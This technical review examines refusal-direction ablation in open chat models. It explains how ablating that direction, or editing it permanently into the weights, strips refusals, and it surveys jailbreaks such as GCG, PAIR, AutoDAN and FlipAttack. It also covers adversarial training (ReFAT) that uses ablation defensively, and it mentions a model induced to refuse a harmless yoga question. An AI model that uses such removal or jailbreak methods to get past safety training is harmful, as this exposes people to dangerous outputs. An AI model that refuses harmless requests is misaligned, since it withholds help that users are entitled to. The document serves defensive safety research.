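# Refusal-Direction Ablation as a Simulated Attack in Safety Training

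## Background: the refusal direction and adversarial training

Refusal-direction ablation edits a chat model's internal activations so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Interpretability researchers described it in 2024 while studying how refusal works, and anyone with a model's weights can use it as an attack. A few training methods use it for defence. During fine-tuning, the developer applies the edit, gives the model harmful requests, and trains it to refuse them anyway. The rationale is that a model that learns to refuse under this edit should also resist prompts people write to trick it. The edit also takes far less computation than searching for such prompts.

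### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, and may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) list the usual techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks on chat models and defences against them. They observe that such training often instils a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The simplest version, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, is called refusal training.

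A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this mechanism, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of odd characters to the end. People who have the model's weights can also fine-tune the refusals away or ablate the refusal direction, which is a removal attack. The training methods described below simulate a removal attack, but largely to defend against jailbreaks.

Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate. In the definition of Mazeika and colleagues, with $N$ attack prompts $x_i$ aimed at a harmful behaviour $y$,

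$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is better for the defender. The number depends on the set-up more than one would like: with the older judges, which simply searched the answer for stock phrases, the length of the generated answer alone could move the rate by up to 30%. Rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods.

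### The residual stream and the difference in means

Inside a transformer (the architecture of all but one of the models below) every token has a vector of numbers attached to it. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. Writing $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and leaving out some details such as normalisation,

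$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Each layer only adds to the output of earlier layers, so what it adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

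Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this vector. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's text, just before the answer begins. For each layer and each of those token positions they took the mean over the harmful prompts, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and the mean over the harmless ones, $\boldsymbol{\nu}$, and subtracted:

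$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert .$$

This is the difference-in-means estimate. The length of the vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ keeps only its direction.

The procedure yields one candidate direction for each layer and position. Using a validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the team picked the candidate whose removal lowered refusal the most. The candidate also had to induce refusal when added, leave the output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged when removed, and come from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition rules out directions that lower refusal simply by blocking the words with which refusals begin. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the selected candidate came from layer 12 of 32.

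### Two tests of control

Arditi and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters to test whether it causes refusal. A direction that only correlates with refusal would be of little use to an attacker or a trainer.

In one test, they added $\mathbf{r}$ to the models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, at a single layer and all token positions, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous because poses can strain the body.

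In the other test, ablation, the team removed the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models then gave unsafe answers instead of refusing. On Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of answers with a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated as safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be safe. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited model explained that it is round.

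Adding the refusal direction requires intervening at only one layer, while ablating it requires intervening at every layer. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a study of false refusals, follows the same approach in its experiments. The difference may be because the residual stream is additive, so a vector added at one layer carries through to later layers, but those layers can also write a removed component back in.

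The edit can also be permanent. Replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}W$ has exactly the same effect as ablating the activations, and doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 of computing. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability dropped by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where edited models did consistently worse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) repeated the ablation on two newer model families, Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5. Compliance with dangerous requests rose, while answers to harmless trivia questions stayed about as good as before. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning instead usually lowered the Llama models' answer quality on the same trivia questions by 10 to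 30 percentage points.

The two tests show that there is a direction that can switch refusal on and off, since the prompts in the final tests did not overlap with those used to select it. They do not show that any difference in means would work, because the team selected each direction for this ability. Arditi and colleagues call the work an existence proof and say they do not know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. One of their side experiments suggests this, because in four base models, which have had no safety training, the direction already responded strongly to harmful prompts and weakly to harmless ones. Safety training seems to link refusal to a representation that the model already had.

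One result in the same paper is evidence against the idea that refusal depends on this direction alone. With its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of HarmBench requests. Without that prompt, the figure was 79.9%. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without), even when the team used Llama's prompt. So in at least one model family, something prevents harmful answers without using the ablated direction. More recent work often assumes several directions from the start. For example, *EmoRSS* (2026) uses a refusal subspace of 32 directions.

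### Three operations under one name

"Removing the refusal direction" can mean three different calculations. A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. If the harmful mean is $(4,1)$ and the harmless mean is $(1,1)$, then $\mathbf{r} = (3,0)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1,0)$, so the first coordinate is the refusal component and the second is everything else. The example uses two activations, $(5,2)$ from a harmful prompt and $(1,3)$ from a harmless one.

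| Operation | Formula | $(5,2)$ becomes | $(1,3)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the component | $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0,3)$ |
| Resetting it to the harmless mean | $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x} + \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol{\nu}$ | $(1,2)$ | $(1,3)$ |
| Subtracting the whole difference | $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}$ | $(2,2)$ | $(-2,3)$ |

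Zeroing and resetting both replace the prompt's component along the direction with a constant. Subtraction only shifts that component by a fixed amount, so a prompt that starts unusually far out, say at $(8,1)$, lands at $(5,1)$, which is still beyond the harmful average.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) explain in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zeroing a component works as intended only if a value of 0 means the concept is absent, which isn't guaranteed. In the example, a harmless prompt has a value of 1, and zeroing changes it to 0. When Marshall et al. zeroed the refusal component in the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it produced gibberish. When they reset the component to the harmless mean instead, the model produced coherent and compliant text.

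*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first of the training methods, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), and reports a similar problem. Performance dropped in early trials with zeroing, so the team switched to the reset. They note that harmless prompts do not centre near zero along the direction in Llama-3 8B Instruct, though they come closer in Gemma 2B, and suggest that this may explain why Arditi and colleagues reported no such damage. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues also zeroed the component in Llama-3 8B Instruct, and the model lost less than a point on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The set-ups also differ in that Yu and colleagues compute a separate direction for each layer, while Arditi and colleagues applied a single direction throughout.

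Subtraction gets past refusal about as well as zeroing does, but it does more harm to ordinary use. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, Arditi and colleagues measured the model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on answers it had itself written to harmless prompts. The loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 with zeroing and 0.441 with subtraction. The damage occurs because subtraction moves the harmless activation to $-2$ in the table, a value that prompts rarely produce. Subtracting only on harmful prompts avoids this, and ReFAT does so in training. Its test attack uses the reset instead, so the training and test perturbations are different operations.

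### Adversarial training

The idea of training a model on attacks against itself is older than chat models. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form for image classifiers, which can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

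Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. If the value of the whole expression is low, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ will succeed, but attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$ may still succeed.

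For refusal, Yu and colleagues place the change $\delta$ in the residual stream. Let $H_x$ be the activations on a harmful request $x$, $y_r$ a refusal and $y_c$ a compliant answer. The goal becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in T(x)} z_\theta(H_x+\delta,\, y_r,\, y_c)\Big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all vectors up to a certain length, and $z$ scores how much more likely the refusal is than the compliant answer. (The paper prints $z$ as one log-probability divided by another, which would go up as refusal became less likely. The accompanying text calls it a log likelihood ratio, $\log p(y_r) - \log p(y_c)$, and only that reading fits the goal.) Max and min have traded places because $z$ measures safety and $L$ measured error.

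Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the inner problem of finding the worst-case attack. Because a prompt consists of discrete tokens, an attacker cannot simply shift it slightly in the worst direction, as one can with pixels, and a single attack may take thousands of evaluations of the model. Ablation training replaces this search with one ready-made perturbation, which requires only a few extra forward passes to compute the refusal direction. Low loss under ablation therefore shows robustness only to ablation, and protection against any other attack has to come from generalisation.

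### Defences and attacks for comparison

Papers on ablation training compare it with methods that search for an attack, which differ mainly in where they perturb the model. Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) together with HarmBench. It is a form of input-space adversarial training that fine-tunes the model on a changing pool of adversarial prompts, which an attack algorithm keeps optimising. CAT (continuous adversarial training) uses gradient descent to find noise that it adds to the token embeddings, the vectors into which the model first converts the prompt. LAT (latent adversarial training) perturbs the residual stream to make a harmful answer as likely as possible. Ablation training resembles LAT but does not search for the perturbation.

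Circuit breakers disrupt the internal processing a model needs to produce a harmful answer, rather than teaching the model to refuse under attack.

Most of the test attacks act on the prompt. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually unreadable, that makes a compliant answer likely. It needs access to the weights, but its suffixes can also work on other models. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only query access and uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and human-written templates are a fixed set of prompts that people had already found to work. In a prefilling attack, the attacker instead supplies the start of the answer, using compliant or harmful text, and the model continues from there.

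### The argument in four premises

The case for ablation as a training exercise, which Yu and colleagues were the first to build into a method, runs as follows.

1. One direction in the residual stream carries refusal.
2. Jailbreaks work by suppressing that direction.
3. Removing the direction during training therefore simulates a jailbreak.
4. A model that learns to refuse without the direction will withstand real attacks.

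The two intervention tests support the claim about a single direction, although Llama-2's system prompt can still prevent many harmful answers after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues' evidence that jailbreaks suppress the direction came from only one adversarial suffix on one model of 1.8 billion parameters, while Yu and colleagues assert it for four attack methods on three models. Even if jailbreaks always suppress the direction, removing it may not simulate them well, because a prompt may also do other things that help it succeed.

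If refusal depended entirely on one direction, a model without that direction would have no way to refuse, and the training could not work. Some other sign of harmfulness must therefore survive the ablation, or the training must create one. Marshall and colleagues, relying on an earlier result about concept erasure, say that projecting out the difference in means removes all linearly readable information about the concept. If so, any remaining sign would have to be a nonlinear pattern, or a difference at other layers and tokens that the estimated direction does not capture.

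## Whether removing the direction resembles a real jailbreak

Training a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed makes sense only if real attacks do something similar. Yu and colleagues argue that they do, because jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction, and because removing it comes close to the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. The evidence that jailbreaks suppress the direction is fairly good, although it doesn't settle whether that is why they succeed. The evidence that removing the direction is close to the worst case is much weaker.

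### The shift that an attack causes

Yu and colleagues ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates) on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, against the chat versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack $\mathcal{A}$ they kept the set $\mathcal{D}$ of requests $x$ whose rewritten version $\mathcal{A}(x)$ drew a harmful answer. At each layer $l$ they then computed the average change in the residual stream,

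$$\mathbf{r}_{\mathcal{A}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ is the activation at the last token of the user's turn. The cosine between this shift and $-\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$, the refusal direction reversed, measures how closely the attack resembles ablation. It is 1 if the attack moves activations straight back along the refusal direction, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

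An attack can strongly suppress the refusal component even when its shift has only a moderate cosine with the reversed refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example from the background section, the harmful mean is $(4,1)$, the harmless mean is $(1,1)$ and the first coordinate is the refusal component. Suppose an attack moves a harmful prompt from $(4,1)$ to $(2,5)$. The refusal component drops from 4 to 2, which is two thirds of the way to the harmless value. The shift is $(-2,4)$, and its cosine with the reversed direction $(-1,0)$ is only $2/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$, because the attack also increases the second coordinate by 4.

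As a baseline, the team pooled the harmful and harmless prompts, split the pool at random, and used the difference between the two halves as a dummy direction. In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks aligned with the reversed refusal direction significantly better than with the dummy at every layer except the earliest ones. The paper plots the cosines but doesn't list their values, and the plot axes end near 0.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral and near 0.8 for Gemma. At a cosine of 0.5, a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. So in Llama-3 and Mistral, ablation leaves out most of what an attack does to the activations, though much of what it leaves out may have nothing to do with refusal, since a longer or stranger prompt changes many things.

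The baseline is also easy to beat. The difference between two random halves has no meaning, so beating it shows only that the alignment isn't due to chance. A harder baseline would be the shift that the same attack causes when wrapped around a harmless request. If a template pushed every prompt the same way, the alignment would be weak evidence of how the model handles harmful ones. The two-dimensional plots, in which the attack arrows run nearly parallel to the reversed refusal direction, also look more convincing than they should. Yu and colleagues chose the plane that best spreads out ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, so the plots don't show what an attack does outside that plane.

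More seriously, the averages cover only successful attacks. Without data on failed attacks, we can't tell whether successful ones suppress the direction more. An average can also hide successful prompts that barely suppressed the direction.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, also measured suppression, but did not say that they limited the measurement to successful attacks. They used 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests) and added two attacks to the four above. PAP rewrites a request using human persuasion techniques. FlipAttack scrambles the request, for example by reversing the word order, and tells the model to decode it and carry it out. For each prompt, they computed the cosine between the activation itself and the refusal direction, averaged over layers. All six attacks lowered this cosine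 substantially "in most cases", by up to 83%.

This measure can exaggerate suppression because it also depends on the rest of the vector. In the example, $(4,1)$ has a cosine of 0.97 with the refusal direction and $(4,5)$ has a cosine of 0.62, a drop of 36% even though the refusal component stayed at 4. However, a transformer's layers normalise the residual stream before they use it, so a component that shrinks relative to everything else does lose influence. The drop probably reflects a real weakening of the refusal signal, but some of it may come from growth in other components, which is different from removing the signal.

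### Putting the component back

To test whether suppression causes the jailbreak, Yu and colleagues undid it. They fed the successful attack prompts to the models again, and at each layer they reset the refusal component to its average on the original requests:

$$\mathbf{h}'(\mathcal{A}(x)) = \mathbf{h}(\mathcal{A}(x)) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}(\mathcal{A}(x)) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{D}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}(x').$$

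In the example, this turns the attacked prompt $(2,5)$ into $(4,5)$ and leaves the attack's other effects in place. All four attacks then succeeded much less often, and the team concluded that jailbreaks work by ablating the refusal direction.

This inference is doubtful because a high refusal component can cause refusal by itself. Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding $\mathbf{r}$. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in Llama-3 8B, where adding the vector at layer 11 made the model refuse 100% of harmless instructions. In the example, adding $(3,0)$ to the harmless mean gives $(4,1)$, so the refusal component ends up at exactly the value to which the restoration experiment resets it. If that value causes refusal whatever the request, restoration would stop any attack, including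 one that avoided refusal through a different mechanism.

One of the team's own checks counts against this objection. To test whether restoration damaged the models, they ran two general benchmarks with the component held at its harmful value. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10, Llama-3 went from 7.24 to 7.07, Mistral from 7.02 to 6.97 and Gemma from 6.60 to 6.74. MMLU scores fell by less than a point. A model that refused everything would do very badly on MT-Bench, so restoration doesn't seem to cause blanket refusal.

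This result is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which adding the direction did cause refusal. The difference may lie in where the teams intervened. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at every token, while Yu and colleagues define their activations at the last token of the user's turn. The choice of prompts may also matter, because MT-Bench questions look nothing like a jailbreak. The missing experiment is to restore the component on harmless requests inside the same attack templates and suffixes. If the models answered those requests and still refused the harmful ones, the causal claim would be well supported.

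Coalson and Hong ran a restoration experiment with a different control. FlipAttack succeeded against Gemma-2 9B 82.0% of the time both before and after augmented refusal training, which teaches the model to break off a harmful answer and refuse. In the trained model, FlipAttack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction during generation lowered the success rate to 0.0%, while using a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%.

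The random vector rules out the explanation that any disturbance of this size would break the attack. It doesn't rule out forced refusal, because there is no reason to expect a random vector to make a model refuse anything. The result also covers only one attack on one model, which the two researchers examined because refusal training had failed there. The other three models for which they report both tests resisted both FlipAttack after the same training (0.5% success at most) and removal of the direction (1 to 2%, against 42.5% for Gemma-2 9B). So among these four models, the one that depends most on the direction is the one FlipAttack succeeds against.

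However, a model that is vulnerable to removing the direction isn't always vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. After latent adversarial training (LAT), Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 51.5% of requests when the direction was removed, but to only 2.0% on average under the six prompt attacks. This is probably because a prompt only partly suppresses the direction, while ablation removes it completely. In that respect the simulated attack is harsher than the real one, which is what a trainer would want.

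### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Yu and colleagues assume that a successful jailbreak changes the model's assessment of the request. In their account, lowering the refusal component makes the model assess a harmful request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues present evidence that this assessment is separate from the model's tendency to refuse, and that some attacks change only one of the two.

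In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the answer begins. Both can carry information about the whole request, but refusal depends heavily on the template tokens. Leaving out the template tokens cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 refused from 96.0% to 58.9%.

The experiment tested whether activations group by harmfulness or by refusal at two tokens, the last instruction token and the last template token. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so telling the two groupings apart requires cases where the model errs. These are harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful requests were closer to other harmful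 requests, and the refused harmless ones were closer to other harmless requests. At the last template token, the requests grouped instead by whether the model refused or accepted them. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

From these groups, the team built a harmfulness score for any prompt,

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{inst}},\,\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{inst}},\,\boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

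where $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last instruction token and $L$ is the number of layers. A positive score means that the prompt lies closer to the harmful mean. The refusal score $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$ has the same form, with activations from the last template token and the means of refused and accepted prompts.

The difference between the means for harmful and harmless requests at the instruction token also gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. To show that the two directions have different effects, the team added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, which reverses the usual link between a harmful request and a negative reply. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed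 "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

That is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the assessment of harm, because the refusal direction may also directly promote the word "No". If adding it raised both the assessed harm and the tendency to say "No", the two effects could cancel out and leave the answer unchanged.

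The team then computed both scores for successful jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. Some persuasive prompts, however, lowered the harmfulness score as well. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that still had a positive harmfulness score in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

| Attack that succeeded | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
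|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

These figures come from a detector that the team was trying to make accurate. They added difficult examples to the harmful group because this improved the detector's results, and they warn that it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Showing that the score tracks harm rather than the oddness of a suffix or template would also require it to stay low for harmless requests that use the same suffix or template. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

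The cosine results may have a simpler explanation. The refusal direction is usually estimated by comparing prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it accepts, at a token where the activations reflect that outcome. Any successful attack ends with the model about to comply, so its activations will resemble those of accepted prompts, however the attack worked. Zhao and colleagues make this point about several earlier studies, including ReFAT. Selecting only successful attacks nearly guarantees some alignment with the refusal direction. Suppression of that direction would then be as much a result of a successful jailbreak as its cause.

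Removing the refusal component might be enough for training, even if reduced refusal is only a symptom of a jailbreak. If every attack has to lower that component, removing it reproduces the end state, and the trainer needn't know how an attack would have reached it. It also matters which other signs of harmfulness survive. The harmfulness signal at the instruction token is a likely one, because its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction, so removing one takes away only about 1% of the other's squared length. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to comply but the harmfulness score hardly changed.

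So ablation is probably a fair imitation of a suffix attack, which suppresses refusal and leaves the harmfulness signal in place. It is a poor imitation of successful persuasion, which can weaken the harmfulness signal that a model trained under ablation would have to use. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since the persuasion attack PAP was weak in Coalson and Hong's tests, succeeding on only 2.2 to 7.5% of requests against five undefended models.

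The surviving signal may also be harder to use than the refusal direction because it varies more between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A model that learns to use this signal to refuse some kinds of harmful request may therefore refuse others less reliably.

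### Is removal the worst an attacker could do?

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation that adversarial training normally searches for. They test this by ranking the direction against random vectors.

They took the HarmBench requests that a model refuses when asked directly. For each request, they added 99 random vectors of length 1 to the residual stream, one at a time and across all layers, and did the same with the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They scored each perturbation by $z$, the safety score from their training goal, which compares a refusal with a compliant answer. The direction's rank, averaged over requests, is

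$$\mathrm{opt}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(1 + \big|\{\delta : z(H_x+\delta) \ge z(H_x+\hat{\mathbf{r}})\}\big|\Big),$$

where $D$ is now the set of refused requests, $\delta$ runs over the 99 random vectors and $H_x$ stands for the activations on request $x$. A rank of 100 means that no random vector did more damage. Directions from the last few layers came close to this.

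The formulas as printed don't support the conclusion. The version published at ICLR still defines $z$ as a ratio of log-probabilities, so an attack can raise the score by making refusal less likely. For example, if the refusal's log-probability falls from $-10$ to $-30$ while the compliant answer's stays at $-40$, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The ranking formula has a second problem, because it adds $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which points from harmless to harmful and so should strengthen refusal. Taken literally, the formulas would give a near-perfect rank to a vector that protects the model, because adding the direction would make refusal more likely, which would lower the ratio, and a low ratio would earn a high rank. These are probably notation errors, and the experiment probably used the intended sign and score, but readers can't confirm this from the published formulas.

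Even with the formulas corrected, the comparison is too easy. The residual stream of Llama-3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the worst direction, with a cosine typically around $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. For small perturbations, the damage is roughly proportional to this cosine. A vector with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore do only about 5% of the maximum damage, but it would still do more than all 99 random vectors about 93% of the time. Its average rank would be 99.9 out of 100, so the test can hardly distinguish it from the true worst case.

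The length of the vectors is also a problem. In Yu and colleagues' plots for Llama-3, activations for different prompts spread over a few tenths of a unit at the first layer, several units in the middle and more than a hundred at the last. A vector of length 1 is therefore larger than the spread at the first layer but negligible at the last. Removing the refusal component is different because the size of the change grows with the activations.

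Only directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. Arditi and colleagues excluded such directions because they may only block the opening words of a refusal. The safety score would reward that, because it compares one fixed refusal with one fixed compliant answer.

A proper test would compare removing the direction with a perturbation optimised to do damage. Coalson and Hong come close to this by comparing removal of the difference in means with removal of a direction found by refusal direction optimisation (RDO), which uses gradients to find a direction with a strong effect on refusal. On undefended Llama-3 8B, the attack success rate was 92.0% with the difference in means and 93.0% with the RDO direction. On Gemma-2 2B, the rates were 91.0% and 93.0%. The difference in means did more damage on Llama-2 7B (66.5% against 63.5%) and Gemma-2 9B (60.0% against 44.0%). An attacker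 who can remove only one direction, and must use the same one for every prompt, would thus find it hard to improve on the difference in means. This result supports using removal as a training attack far better than the ranking does.

But real attackers can use other methods, and in the same experiments some of these worked better than removing the direction against undefended Gemma-2 9B. FlipAttack succeeded on 82.0% of requests and AutoDAN on 81.0%, compared with 60.0% for removing the direction. Either these prompts help the attacker in some way besides suppressing the direction, or the estimated direction captures only part of what they suppress.

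## Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues' ReFAT differs from refusal training in only one way. On about half of the training steps, it removes the refusal direction from the activations on harmful requests. Comparing the two methods on the same data therefore shows the effect of the removal.

### One training step

The training data consist of harmful requests with refusals, $\mathcal{D}_r$, and harmless requests with helpful answers, $\mathcal{D}_u$. Each step runs as follows.

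1. Draw a batch of harmful requests with their refusals and a batch of harmless requests with their answers.
2. On every fourth step, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests and compute a new difference in means for each layer. On the other steps, reuse the most recent one.
3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, remove each layer's direction from the activations on the harmful requests, in roughly the last 75% of the layers (8 to 32 in Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, 7 to 28 in Gemma 7B). On tails, leave the activations alone.
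4. Measure how unlikely the model finds the target refusals.
5. Measure how unlikely it finds the helpful answers to the harmless requests, always with nothing removed.
6. Add the two losses and update the weights.

A single random draw decides whether the direction is removed for the whole batch, so in each step the model is trained to refuse either with the direction intact or without it. The team tried removal probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety under attack and safety without one. At a probability of 1, the model would never be trained to refuse with the direction intact, as it will be when people use the model.

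Refusal feature adversarial training recomputes the refusal direction because the model's activations change as its weights do. If training kept removing the direction computed from the original model, the model could learn to write its refusal signal along a slightly different direction, which the removal would miss. However, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced DeepRefusal, reports a better balance of robustness and general ability with one fixed direction than with recomputed ones.

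The team also chose the layers by trial and error. They tried all layers and the last 75%, 50% and 25%, and found training most stable with the last 75% or 50%. This fits their earlier finding that the shifts caused by jailbreaks align with the refusal direction in all but the earliest layers.

The developer ablates the refusal direction only during training and releases an ordinary set of weights. In use, the model has both its refusal direction and whatever it learned to rely on when the direction was missing. The hope is that this second basis for refusal will still work when a jailbreak suppresses the direction.

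### The loss

Written out, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\Big[p\,\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,\mathbf{H}(x)-\mathbf{R}\big) + (1-p)\,\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,\mathbf{H}(x)\big)\Big]\\ &-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\log f_\theta\big(y\mid x,\,\mathbf{H}(x)\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

Here $f_\theta(y\mid x,\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$, $\mathbf{H}(x)$ stands for the activations on request $x$ across the layers, $\mathbf{R}$ for the current set of refusal directions, one per layer, and $p = 0.5$ for the probability of removal. Setting $p = 0$ gives refusal training. (The paper prints the formula without the logarithms but calls it a negative log-likelihood, so they belong there.)

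Suppose a model gives the target refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.05 with the direction removed. Its loss on that request is $-0.5\ln 0.05 - 0.5\ln 0.9 \approx 1.50 + 0.05$. Nearly all of the loss comes from the case with the direction removed, so training changes the model's behavior most in that case. Once the probability with the direction removed rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.40.

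To lower the loss, the model has to base its refusal on something other than the removed component. Coalson and Hong describe ReFAT as a way to harden a model's existing refusal mechanism. That seems only partly right, because a model that still refuses with the direction gone must have another way to refuse, even if training only strengthened a weak one. One candidate is the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the last instruction token.

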